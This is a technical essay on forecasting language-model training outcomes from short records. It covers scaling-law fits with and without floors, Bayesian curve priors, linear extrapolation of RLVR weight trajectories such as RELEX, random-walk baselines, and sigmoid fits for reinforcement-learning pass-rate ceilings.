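A developer who checked only the quality of the fit could accept either a free floor or a floor forced to zero, because $R^2$, the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, was above 0.99 for both. All the runs shared one random seed, so these values do not reflect variation between seeds. Ferbach and colleagues concluded that a single exponent was averaging over two regimes, and preferred a broken power law, which allows for both. Switching to that form moved the estimated floor again, to 0.106.

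Leaving out the floor is a bigger mistake. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses of six Pythia models, a public series of language models of different sizes. Omitting the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. They also point out that it is hard to subtract the floor first and then fit a straight line on logarithmic axes. This requires an extremely accurate value for the floor, which is often unavailable until one has fitted the whole curve.

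A record that covers a wide enough range of compute can show whether a power law for loss needs a floor. Ferbach and colleagues read data off OpenAI's published figure for GPT-4 and the smaller models used to predict its loss, which covers about ten orders of magnitude of compute. A power law fitted to these data had an $R^2$ of 0.96 without a floor and 0.9999 with one.

The exponent that best fits a short record does not always give the best predictions. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) shows this for an image classifier trained on up to 500 million examples. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly coincided over that range. An exponent of 0.24 fit best, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion examples. The paper recommends judging a fit by how well it predicts data held back from the end of the record.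 This is a better test, but holding back the second half only tests a forecast to twice the range used for fitting.

Before trusting an exponent, a developer can test it with little compute by fixing it at several values, refitting everything else each time, and seeing how quickly the fit gets worse. *Data Predictability Shapes Weibull Weight-Scale Growth in Transformer Training* (2026) did this for a saturating curve whose data reached the plateau. $R^2$ was 0.99988 at the best exponent, 1.69, and dropped to 0.954 at 1.0 and 0.942 at 3.0, so the data determined the exponent. According to the paper, a direct fit over a narrow range would have pushed the exponent to the edge of its permitted values.

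The other check is to split the record in two and fit each half separately. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) did this and found a smaller slope in the second half in every case, although a high $R^2$ for the whole record had suggested a single constant exponent.

### Flat records

A flat record does not even show whether training has saturated. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes power-law decay as the middle part of a curve that is flat at both ends, with an early plateau where the model can only make a best guess and a late one at the floor. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that if the error has been flat so far, training may have saturated or the error may still fall sharply. If a developer logs accuracy instead, the change still to come would be a rise. The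 S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement-learning runs is also flat at both ends.

The level of the plateau sometimes gives a clue. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed a curve for the error $\varepsilon$ after $x$ examples that includes the early plateau:

$$\frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\infty}{(\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon)^{\alpha}} = \beta\,x^{c}$$

Here $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the floor and $\varepsilon_0$ is the error of random guessing, which is fixed in advance. The exponent $c$ is negative, and $\alpha$ controls how long the curve stays near $\varepsilon_0$. The curve was tested on an artificial problem in which 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, so the true floor was exactly 0.2. It extrapolated accurately even when the data included the early plateau, while an ordinary power law with a floor did so only when every data point lay in the power-law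 stretch.

The improvement comes partly from knowing $\varepsilon_0$. A record that is flat at the level of random guessing probably belongs to the early plateau. A pretrained model stuck at 30 per cent on mathematics problems has no such reference point, so 30 per cent could be where learning starts or where it ends.

### What a prior adds

A Bayesian forecast starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible curves before anyone looks at the record, and updates them on the data. If the two runs at the start of this section begin with equal odds, twenty measurements over 200 steps, each with noise of half a percentage point, would typically move the odds to only about 1.02:1. The record therefore barely changes the developer's belief about the ceiling. A good prior is still useful, but the information about the ceiling comes from whatever justified the prior, such as earlier runs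 that went further.

Lee, Lee and colleagues built their prior from synthetic curves. Some fall smoothly, some fall in several stretches with different shapes, and others fall, rise and fall again. The last group imitates double descent, in which the error rises for a while as models or datasets grow and then falls again. They trained a transformer on 1.6 million of these curves to predict a probability distribution for the rest of a curve from its first part.

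The network's forecasts had a typical error of 2.7 per cent on 192 curves from language-model training, compared with 4.1 per cent for the best conventional curve fit. On 16 curves with double descent, the errors were 3.4 and 4.7 per cent. The network also gave better probabilities for the unseen points than the other Bayesian methods did over a range of record lengths.

The gains depended on how well the prior matched the curves. When the synthetic curves contained only smooth falls, the error on double descent was 7.1 per cent. Adding breaks and rises reduced it to 3.3 per cent, but on a set of simpler language curves the rises increased the error from 1.5 to 1.9 per cent. The researchers had also adjusted the prior by hand until its curves looked like real ones from various domains. The results are therefore encouraging for familiar kinds of curve but provide little evidence about unfamiliar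 ones.

The prior also excludes some futures. If a synthetic record ends on a falling stretch, the rest of the curve continues that stretch with no further break. Lee, Lee and colleagues chose this rule because almost anything could happen after a fall, and allowing for it would have made the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. Among the double-descent examples they discuss, the one failure is a record that ended before the rise began. Narrow intervals under this prior therefore offer little reassurance to a developer worried about an unexpected turn for the worse, because the prior excludes that turn.

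### Curves that dip, and different causes of the same curve

Could a theory of learning supply better constraints than a collection of past curves? Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, derives learning curves from a simple model in which a learner meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it occurs. If situation $k$ has probability $p_k$, the expected share still unmastered after $D$ examples is

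$$x(D) = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^D$$

With $K$ equally likely situations, the curve is close to the exponential $e^{-D/K}$. If the probabilities fall off as $k^{-(1+\beta)}$, with a long tail of rare situations, the curve becomes a power law with exponent $\beta/(1+\beta)$. How the curve continues depends on situations much rarer than one in $D$, but most of these have not occurred within the record, so the record contains little information about how many there are.

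A sum of exponentials like the one in the linear-dynamics model can also produce a power law, if the sizes and rates of its components follow a suitable distribution. With an initial rate $\gamma$ and a gamma distribution of shape $\alpha$, the remaining error is $(1+\gamma t/\alpha)^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma t = 0.1$ this is 0.909, while a single exponential with the same initial rate gives 0.905. At $\gamma t = 10$ the values are 0.09 and 0.00005. So a developer who has observed only the first tenth of a time constant could have almost no idea which curve the run is following. Novikov argues that the learner's internal structure cannot be inferred from even a complete curve, because different mechanisms produce the same shape.

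Novikov proves that, in this model, the learning level cannot fall if the learner never forgets and the mix of situations stays the same. A falling score in the model therefore implies either forgetting or a change in that mix, and a developer can look for each separately. Because the model leaves out generalisation and transfer between situations, a falling score in a real network could have other causes. Novikov treats predicting the final level from an initial segment as a problem of identifying a model from an incomplete record, and lists existing approaches, including mixtures of curve families and Bayesian neural networks, but doesn't offer a new one.

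### More seeds or a longer record

Averaging over $m$ runs with different seeds reduces independent noise by a factor of $\sqrt m$, and comparing the runs shows how much they vary. But they all stop at the same step, so even together they contain very little of the bend needed to estimate the ceiling.

A longer record is much better for that purpose. If the developer spreads the same 20 measurements over twice as many steps, the standard error of the slope halves and that of the bending coefficient falls to a quarter. Matching that precision for the bend with runs of the original length would mean averaging 16 of them, which takes eight times as many training steps as the single longer run. To reduce the standard error to half the true coefficient for the run with the 0.2 ceiling, the developer would need about 350 runs of 200 steps, or one run of roughly 870. These figures are rough because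 they assume the second-order expansion and independent noise, but the advantage of the longer run is very large. Taking 20 measurements over 2,000 steps would leave almost no doubt about which of the two ceilings applies.

A longer record helps only while the same law holds, because a record that spans two regimes can give a precise estimate of an average that describes neither. If the record consists of separate runs of different sizes, the developer can also choose which size to train next. Lee, Lee and colleagues started from four points on a curve and repeatedly added the point where their network's predictions were most uncertain, and its forecasts improved consistently. A developer following a single run can't do this, because observing step 2,000 requires training through the steps before it.

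## Extending a straight line through model weights

A developer who has saved checkpoints can try to forecast the weights themselves. If the weights move in nearly straight lines during RLVR, the developer can extend those lines to step 1,000, load the predicted weights as a model and measure anything they like on it.

### How straight the paths are

Wang and colleagues fitted a separate line to each weight as a function of the training step, leaving out weights that never changed. They then did the same for the model's outputs. The starting model generated 64 solutions to each AIME24 problem, and the researchers recorded the log-probability that every later checkpoint assigned to each token in those solutions. Keeping the texts fixed separates changes in the probabilities the model assigns from changes in the text it generates.

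The results cover 13 runs, 12 with RLVR and one with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The RLVR runs used models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and three algorithms. The median $R^2$ ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 for weights and from 0.73 to 0.84 for token log-probabilities. In each run, 70 to 82 per cent of the weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. The token log-probabilities that changed most also tended to change most steadily. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable, while the probabilities of tokens in the middle of a calculation hardly changed.

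In the supervised run, the medians were only 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for tokens. But that run also used a different model, different data and a learning rate a thousand times the usual RLVR rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the type of training.

A log-probability cannot rise in a straight line for ever, because its maximum is zero. A token that starts with a probability of one half and gains 0.1 in log-probability every 100 steps would reach certainty after about 690 steps. The trend must therefore stop being linear by then, even if nothing unusual happens in training.

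### Why the paths might be straight

Wang and colleagues tested and ruled out several obvious explanations for the straight paths. Weights that had changed by more than 5 per cent still had an average $R^2$ above 0.7, so the straightness is not just an effect of tiny changes. The paths also stayed straight when they replaced the Adam-type optimiser with plain gradient descent, and when they started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning.

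They attribute this to the noise that comes from assigning credit only by the final answer. Most of the noisy pushes on individual tokens cancel when averaged over many answers, leaving a consistent push towards the most frequent successful patterns.

To test this, they added noise to supervised fine-tuning by flipping the sign of the loss on randomly chosen tokens. The median $R^2$ for weights rose from 0.43 to 0.58. Flipping the sign for whole sequences, each cut off at a random point, raised it to 0.57. More noise made the paths straighter up to a point, after which they became less straight.

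This is evidence that noise can straighten a path, but 0.58 is still well below the RLVR values. Flipping the sign of a fraction $q$ of the tokens also multiplies the average gradient by $1-2q$. With a quarter flipped, the average gradient halves, so the model may be at an earlier, straighter part of its learning curve. With half flipped, the average gradient is zero and only random movement remains, which could explain why very high noise made the paths less straight.

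Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem. Write $\delta$ for the change in the weights since the start and $\varphi(y)$ for the gradient of the log-probability of answer $y$. The theorem assumes lazy training: within some distance of the start, $\varphi(y)$ changes by at most $\mu\|\delta\|$, and this change stays small. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, the average GRPO gradient is then

$$g = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v + \text{error},\qquad \|\text{error}\| \le \frac{(\|K\|+2\mu)\,\|\delta\| + 2CL\,\|\delta\|^2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

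Here $v$ is the average of $\varphi$ over the starting model's correct answers, and $K$ measures how much those answers differ in the direction they push. $L$ is the largest size of $\varphi$ at the start, and $C$ is a constant that reflects curvature. While $\delta$ is small, the gradient keeps pointing along $v$.

The theorem concerns the average gradient, so it does not involve noise. It derives a straight path from lazy training, so the case for noise as the cause still depends on the injection test. The speed along the path also varies. The factor in front of $v$ rises from 0.5 at 20 per cent correct to 2 at 80 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe this range as moderate, but it would quadruple the speed. As $p$ approaches 1, the factor grows without limit while the real gradient shrinks to zero, so the approximation must fail before the model masters its training problems.

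Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the lazy-training assumption may not hold in very long runs. The theorem also assumes a fixed mix of problems. If the developer makes the problems harder as training proceeds, the researchers expect the path to consist of several straight segments.

### Projecting a checkpoint forward

The simplest forecast uses two checkpoints, at steps $t_0$ and $t_1$:

$$W_{t'} = W_{t_0} + \beta\,(W_{t_1} - W_{t_0}),\qquad \beta = \frac{t'-t_0}{t_1-t_0}$$

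Extrapolation multiplies any random displacement in the later checkpoint by $\beta$. In the projection from steps 0 and 300, $\beta$ was about 3 at the best target, near step 900. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline at more distant targets to these amplified errors. They recommend placing the first checkpoint 20 to 30 per cent of the way through the available record, to skip the unstable start, and the second at the end. The best $\beta$ depends on the task, and they advise tuning it on a validation set. This tuning selects the target that scores best, which helps a developer build a good model but does not forecast what the run will do at a step chosen in advance.

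Alternating projection with real training keeps each projection short. The developer trains for $m$ real steps, extends the line from the starting weights to the ending weights by $n$ steps, and then resumes real training from the projected weights. With $m=20$ and $n=100$, Wang and colleagues passed 38 per cent on AIME24 after 180 real steps, whereas ordinary training needed 1,100 steps to reach that level. They describe this as a 6.1-fold speedup. The real and projected steps total about 1,080, so a projected step advanced training roughly as far as a real one.

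Raising the learning rate does not have the same effect. The correlation between a single step's gradient and the dominant direction of movement was below 0.03, so larger steps mostly amplify noise. Averaging over 20 steps cancels some of that noise before the projection.

These results support short forecasts that real training keeps correcting. They give less support to a single forecast from step 20 to step 1,100, because the developer had to run eight more stretches of training to get there. The benefits also varied by benchmark. With 1,200 real steps, re-grounding raised AIME24 accuracy from 38.3 to 41.2 per cent, but the LiveCodeBench score fell from 28.6 to 27.6.

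### RELEX step by step

A line drawn through two checkpoints leaves out everything between them. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RELEX, a method that uses every checkpoint in the record and treats each tensor (a matrix or other block of weights) separately.

1. Subtract the starting weights from the weights at each observed step, and stack these changes as the rows of a matrix $M$.
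2. Find the leading singular direction $v_1$ of $M$, the single direction that accounts for as much of the movement as possible.
3. Project each row onto $v_1$. This gives one number per step, the coefficient $c_t$.
4. Fit a line $c(t) = at + b$ to these coefficients by least squares.
5. Extend the line to the target step $T$ and set the predicted weights to $W_0 + (aT+b)\,v_1$.

Suppose a tensor has just two weights, which have moved by (0.74, 0.68), (1.54, 1.28) and (2.46, 1.72) after 25, 50 and 75 steps. The leading direction is (0.8, 0.6), and the coefficients along it are 1, 2 and 3. A line fitted to these coefficients reaches 20 at step 500, so the predicted change is (16, 12). The two-checkpoint formula applied to steps 0 and 75 gives about (16.4, 11.5), because it multiplies the last checkpoint's deviation from the leading direction by 6.7.

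The whole calculation takes very little compute compared with training. Wei and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps each on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They then compared RELEX's prediction from an early part of each run with the fully trained model.

| Model | Start | Full run | RELEX | Steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 75 |
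| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 100 |

Unless stated otherwise, scores are the percentage of MATH test problems answered correctly. RELEX used 15 to 20 per cent of the training steps. Averaged over MATH and five harder competition sets, RELEX scored 30.0 per cent on the smallest model, compared with 28.4 for full training. The corresponding scores were 43.0 and 42.3 on the middle model, and 46.2 and 47.1 on the largest.

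The match is impressive, but most of the gain came early. For the smallest model, RELEX's prediction for step 100 already scored 67.8. A developer who used that prediction and assumed no further change would have missed the final score by 3.7 points, out of a total gain of 23.3. RELEX clearly did better than that, but the stretch it forecast contained only about a sixth of the improvement.

### Ten to twenty times the record

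Wei and colleagues claim more for RELEX than a match at step 500. They say it can predict checkpoints 10 to 20 times beyond the observed steps with continued improvement, and give the example of observing 50 steps and extrapolating to 1,000. This is the horizon in the running example. Their own results at that distance are much less encouraging:

| Model | Steps observed | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
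|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50 | 70.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 125 | 70.9 | 71.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50 | 84.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 125 | 83.7 | 73.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50 | 84.7 | 57.4 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 125 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 85.6 |

When the line was extended from 50 observed steps, all three models scored lower at step 1,000 than at step 500, and the largest fell far below the 73.9 per cent it had scored before training. The smallest model still performed well at ten times the length of the record, scoring 71.2 per cent at step 1,000 from 100 observed steps. Across all four record lengths, three of the twelve forecasts for step 1,000 came within three percentage points of the full run's final score.

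That final score is also the wrong comparison beyond step 500, because the real runs stopped there. Nobody knows what they would have scored at step 1,000, so the later columns show how long the projected model keeps working but don't measure forecast accuracy.

A longer training record made the distant forecasts much better on the 8-billion-weight model but much worse on the 4-billion-weight model. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers must choose the window empirically for each family of models, perhaps by monitoring whether the leading direction drifts. A developer with only 50 steps of a new run can't yet check whether a longer record would help or hurt.

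The choice of curve matters even at shorter distances. For the smallest model, Wei and colleagues replaced the line with a cubic polynomial fitted to 75 observed steps. The model predicted for step 200 had an accuracy of 17.8 per cent, and the one predicted for step 500 had 0.1 per cent. A cubic term grows almost 300-fold between steps 75 and 500, so a small error in its coefficient overwhelms the rest of the prediction.

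A small neural network fitted to the same coefficients scored 72.1 per cent at step 500, against 71.6 for the line, but it was behind at steps 100, 200 and 400. Wei and colleagues preferred the line because it was simpler and no other choice was consistently better. Even if they tested on all 5,000 problems in the standard MATH test set, each score would have a standard error of about 0.6 of a point, so a difference of half a point is weak evidence either way. Fitting lines to the raw weights gave 70.7 per cent, and using five or ten directions per tensor gave 70.6 and 70.5. These differences are small too. There is stronger evidence that a flexible curve can fail completely where a line does not.

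### Two rival methods

RELEX followed an earlier method, AlphaRL, which Cai, Cao and colleagues introduced in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025). They applied the singular value decomposition to each weight matrix's change at a single checkpoint, instead of to a stack of checkpoints. When they rescaled the leading component to the size of the full change and added only that to the starting model, they recovered about 99 per cent of the trained model's reasoning performance on average. This did not hold for supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs).

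AlphaRL then fits a linear relation between these leading components and accuracy, without using the training step. To make a prediction, the developer chooses a target accuracy and solves for the update that should produce it. The target is set relative to the accuracy of the fully trained model, which a real forecaster would not know. AlphaRL therefore estimates the final weights given the run's final accuracy, but does not predict when training will reach them.

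Given 40 per cent of a training run on an 8-billion-weight model, AlphaRL averaged 53.3 over six benchmarks with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DAPO, compared with 53.4 for the full run. With GRPO, another of the three algorithms tested, the averages were 49.4 and 51.5. Given only 10 per cent of the GRPO run, AlphaRL reached 43.4, less than the 45.3 that actual training had reached by the 40 per cent mark. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their findings lack a rigorous theoretical foundation and that the method depends on the stability of the underlying algorithm.

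Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, dispute that the trajectory is linear. They fitted lines to the leading components at the first 10 checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the parameter updates, the out-of-sample $R^2$ was negative, meaning the line predicted the held-out values less accurately than their average would have.

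This is a better test than a good fit to the whole path, but a forecast with a negative $R^2$ can still be useful. Suppose a coefficient takes the values 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 at the held-out checkpoints, and the line overestimates each by 0.15. The errors are only 10 to 14 per cent, but $R^2$ is −0.125 because the coefficient varies so little over the test. The measured object also differs from RELEX's, because a leading component recomputed at each checkpoint can rotate, while RELEX fixes one direction for the entire record and measures only movement along it.

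Chen and colleagues propose a nonlinear method, NExt. They train with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and save a checkpoint every 10 steps for 150 steps. A small neural network learns to predict the change over the next 50 steps from the total change so far and the most recent change. They then apply 1.5 times the predicted change and train for 100 more real steps. After these 250 real steps, a 7-billion-weight model averaged 24.2 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 24.0 after 400 ordinary steps and 23.1 after 250. Using 37.5 per cent fewer steps is useful, but the final 100 steps can repair errors in the prediction, so the score does not measure the prediction's accuracy.

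### What a random walk looks like

A straight-looking path is weaker evidence of a trend than it seems. In a random walk with no trend, each value is the previous one plus a random step. Nelson and Kang (1983) found in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that a line fitted to such a series has an $R^2$ of around 0.44 however long the series is, and that conventional tests are strongly biased towards finding a trend.

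Weights that receive a noisy update at every step move in something close to a random walk, so 0.44 is a more sensible baseline than zero. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the supervised run had a median of 0.43, which makes it about as straight as a random walk with no trend. Their RLVR runs were well above the baseline, which suggests real drift.

The baseline is much higher for RELEX because taking the leading direction smooths the path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that a long random walk in very many dimensions also has most of its variance in a few directions. When they examined two real image classifiers, they found that the variance was spread across directions much as it is in a random walk with drift.

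The same idea can be applied to RELEX's own procedure. In a driftless walk with independent steps of equal size, the changes at steps $s$ and $t$ share only the steps up to the earlier of the two, so their inner product is proportional to $\min(s,t)$. For a record of length $T$, the leading coefficient then follows

$$c(t) \propto \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right)$$

which is a quarter of a sine wave and looks nearly straight. Wei and colleagues compared RELEX's predictions from 75 steps with the real weights of their smallest model, so it is possible to set their measurements beside what a driftless walk would give. Cosine similarity is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

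| Measure | Driftless walk | RLVR run |
|---|---|---|
| Leading direction's share of the top five | 84% | 81% (one tensor) |
| $R^2$ of the line through its coefficient | 0.96 | above 0.98 for most tensors |
| Cosine with the real change, step 100 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Cosine with the real change, step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Predicted length ÷ real length, step 100 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Predicted length ÷ real length, step 500 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

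The agreement is so close that neither the dominance of one direction nor the near-linear path of its coefficient is good evidence that training is predictable. The slightly higher $R^2$ suggests some drift, but the weight forecast at step 500 is about as far off as it would be without any. A predicted change that is 2.7 times as long as the real one, and has a cosine of 0.35 with it, misses by about 2.5 times the real change's length. If these averages are typical of individual tensors, the developer would have come closer to the real weights by predicting no change.

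Training cannot have been a pure random walk, though, because the predicted model solved far more problems than the starting model. The leading direction plausibly contains a weak systematic component along with a lot of accumulated noise. Random movement spread over billions of weights may barely affect the answers at first, while a consistent push changes them. This would also fit the collapses at step 1,000, since extending the line amplifies the noise as well as the signal. A developer could test this hypothesis by adding random changes of the same size to the starting model and measuring how much its performance drops.

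### A better model is not a better forecast

The weights RELEX predicted for step 500 were far from the real ones, yet the two models' scores differed by a tenth of a point. Very different weights can give the same accuracy, so a matching score is weak evidence that the predicted model resembles the real one in other ways.

Some extrapolated models outperform the run they extend. Wang and colleagues also projected the model's raw outputs, rather than its weights, forward from two checkpoints. This gave 44.6 per cent accuracy on AIME24, compared with 41.9 per cent for standard training. They suggest that the projection continues the early improvement while avoiding late damage such as entropy collapse, in which a model's outputs become so predictable that it stops exploring alternatives. This is useful for building a better model, but as a forecast of the real run it was 2.7 points too high,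 and if their explanation is right, it missed the late deterioration that a developer would most want to foresee.

The weights also stopped moving in a straight line near entropy collapse. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the collapse causes this or the weights leave the line first. If they leave it first, the departure could serve as an early warning, but the developer would have to keep training and monitoring the model to detect it.

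A model's scores may not rise steadily even if its weights move in a straight line. In Wang and colleagues' baseline run, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 2.4 points between steps 200 and 800 and then stayed flat until step 1,200. A developer who extrapolates the weights still has to test the predicted model to estimate accuracy, and the estimate is only as reliable as the predicted weights.

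In a more convincing test, the developer would fix the record length, the curve and the target step before the run reaches that step. They would then compare the prediction with the real checkpoint problem by problem, and with the simple forecast that nothing changes after the record ends. The evidence so far also comes from a fairly narrow range of training. Wei and colleagues studied one algorithm on mathematics with three models from the Qwen family, and Wang and colleagues did not test models above 32 billion weights or runs with learned reward models.

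## Fitting a saturating curve to predict the ceiling

A developer who only wants to forecast a score can fit a curve to earlier scores without using the model's weights. The curve has to level off, because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. The straight line in the running example passes that limit at step 1,750.

For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

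$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute so far in GPU-hours, $R_C$ is the pass rate (the share of correct answers on held-out problems), and $R_0$ is the pass rate at zero compute. The record has to determine three parameters:

- $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the midpoint, the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
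- $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

For the longest run, the fitted values were $A = 0.645$, $B = 1.70$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}} = 10{,}909$. On that curve, the run reaches 76 per cent of its total gain at twice the midpoint compute and 98 per cent at ten times. Near the ceiling, doubling the compute divides the remaining gap by about $2^B$, or 3.2.

Write $g$ for the gain so far and $G = A - R_0$ for the total gain. The slope of the curve against the logarithm of compute is then

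$$\frac{dg}{d\ln C} = B\,g\left(1 - \frac{g}{G}\right)$$

On a sigmoid, the gain per doubling of compute grows at first and then shrinks as the room for improvement runs out. A developer who fits a sigmoid instead of a line no longer assumes a constant slope, but still assumes that the curve's three parameters stay constant.

### Why the ceiling is invisible before the midpoint

Let $x = (C/C_{\mathrm{mid}})^B$. The sigmoid becomes

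$$R_C - R_0 = (A-R_0)\,\frac{x}{1+x} = \frac{A-R_0}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^B}\;C^B\,(1 - x + x^2 - \dots)$$

Well below the midpoint, $x$ is small and the bracket is close to 1. With $B = 1.7$, the first correction is only about 6 per cent at a fifth of the midpoint. A record confined to this range can determine $B$ and the ratio $q = (A-R_0)/C_{\mathrm{mid}}^B$, but not the ceiling, because for any ceiling $A$, a midpoint of $((A-R_0)/q)^{1/B}$ gives almost the same early curve. The ceiling and time constant of an exponential trade off in the same way.

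The problem persists for longer than this suggests, because a change in $B$ can offset part of the correction. For example, one run might gain 0.30 in total, with $B = 1.7$ and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, and another 0.60, with $B = 1.44$ and a midpoint of about 21,400 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Gain, first run | Gain, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 6,500 | 0.097 | 0.091 |
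| 10,000 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 20,000 | 0.229 | 0.285 |
| 100,000 | 0.294 | 0.541 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The two curves differ by at most about 0.6 percentage points between 1,500 and 10,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues evaluate on 16,000 answers at a time, which gives a sampling error of up to 0.4 points. Many such evaluations could distinguish the curves if their errors were independent, but errors from neighbouring checkpoints usually aren't.

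By the slope equation, the gain per doubling is largest at the midpoint, so a developer can plot the score against the logarithm of compute and look for the steepest part. If the curve is still getting steeper, the record has not reached the midpoint and a fitted ceiling is very unreliable.

### What the long forecasts tested

Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, leaving out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours. They tried every combination of 71 ceilings and 100 midpoints, found the best $B$ for each, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

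Besides forecasting the longest run from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a Llama-4 Scout run and compared it with the run up to 45,000. Llama-4 Scout is a larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token. They also tested forecasts from 8,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours on a set of shorter runs of the 8-billion-weight model. In each case, the later measurements stayed close to the extrapolated curve.

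These are real forecasts on long runs, and they worked. But the fitted parameters imply that most of the improvement had already happened by the end of the record:

| Run | Midpoint | Fitted up to | Tested up to | Share of gain at end of fit | Share at end of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, longest run | 10,909 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 93% | 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 16,000 | 45,000 | 90% | 98% |
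| 8 billion weights, standard run | 2,542 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 90% | 97% |

In the longest run, about 5 per cent of the total gain came during the forecast period. Even if the pass rate had started at zero, a developer who assumed no change after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been wrong by only about 3 percentage points. The forecast's success is good evidence that a stable run continues to level off as the sigmoid predicts, but hardly any evidence that a developer can find the ceiling from a record that stops at or before the midpoint.

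The tests also reached only two to three times the fitted range, while the developer in the running example wants to go 20 times as far, and from a worse starting point. In most of these runs, the discarded stretch covered about 1,000 steps, roughly one pass through the training problems. The reward rose quickly and almost linearly during that pass, and followed the sigmoid only afterwards. If a developer used the same recipe and planned 1,000 steps, almost the whole run would fall within the stretch that Khatri and colleagues discarded.

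The held-out problems also resembled those in training. Results on outside benchmarks generally followed the same trend, but runs with smaller batches stopped improving on those benchmarks early, while their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

### How much the curve and the window matter

For a pass rate, the power law that researchers usually fit to losses becomes $R_C = A - D/C^B$. The sigmoid reduces to this form at high compute, with $D = (A-R_0)\,C_{\mathrm{mid}}^B$. The two curves differ at lower compute, which led to very different estimated ceilings for the longest run. Fitted to that run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, while the sigmoid gave 0.645. The run levelled off near 0.65.

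The power law failed because its gain per doubling of compute can only shrink. When gains grow early in the record, the best-fitting power law is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which requires a very high ceiling. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74. The prediction was right only when all the data came from the flattening part of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

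The sigmoid was much less sensitive to where the fit started. Its ceiling was 0.645 whether the fit started at zero, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours, and 0.655 when Khatri and colleagues used the whole run. However, all these windows extended to at least 50,000 GPU-hours, more than four times the midpoint. The comparisons therefore don't show how the estimate changes when the window ends earlier, which a developer with a short record needs to know.

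To measure the variation between runs, Khatri and colleagues trained the same recipe three times. The fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015 either way, so they adopted a margin of error of 0.02. That margin is based on only three runs, which were stable and lasted 16,000 GPU-hours, more than six times their midpoint. The margin for a shorter record could be far larger. The fit also allowed only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80. If the data don't determine the ceiling, the fitted value can end up at one of these limits and be mistaken for an estimate.

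### The ceiling belongs to the recipe

The fitted ceiling depends partly on how the model is trained, so it shouldn't be read as the most that the model can learn. In an experiment by Khatri and colleagues, one software system generated answers and another updated the weights, and the two computed slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training loss contains the ratio of these probabilities, so small numerical mismatches distort the updates. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both systems raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same model and training problems.

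The two ceilings came from early experiments, which typically ran for only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so their exact values are somewhat uncertain. The difference between them is still more than four times the margin of error from the longer runs.

Other settings also changed the ceiling. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.610 to 0.645, and larger batches raised it too. DAPO, a commonly used algorithm, limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. Raising this limit first increased the ceiling and then lowered it.

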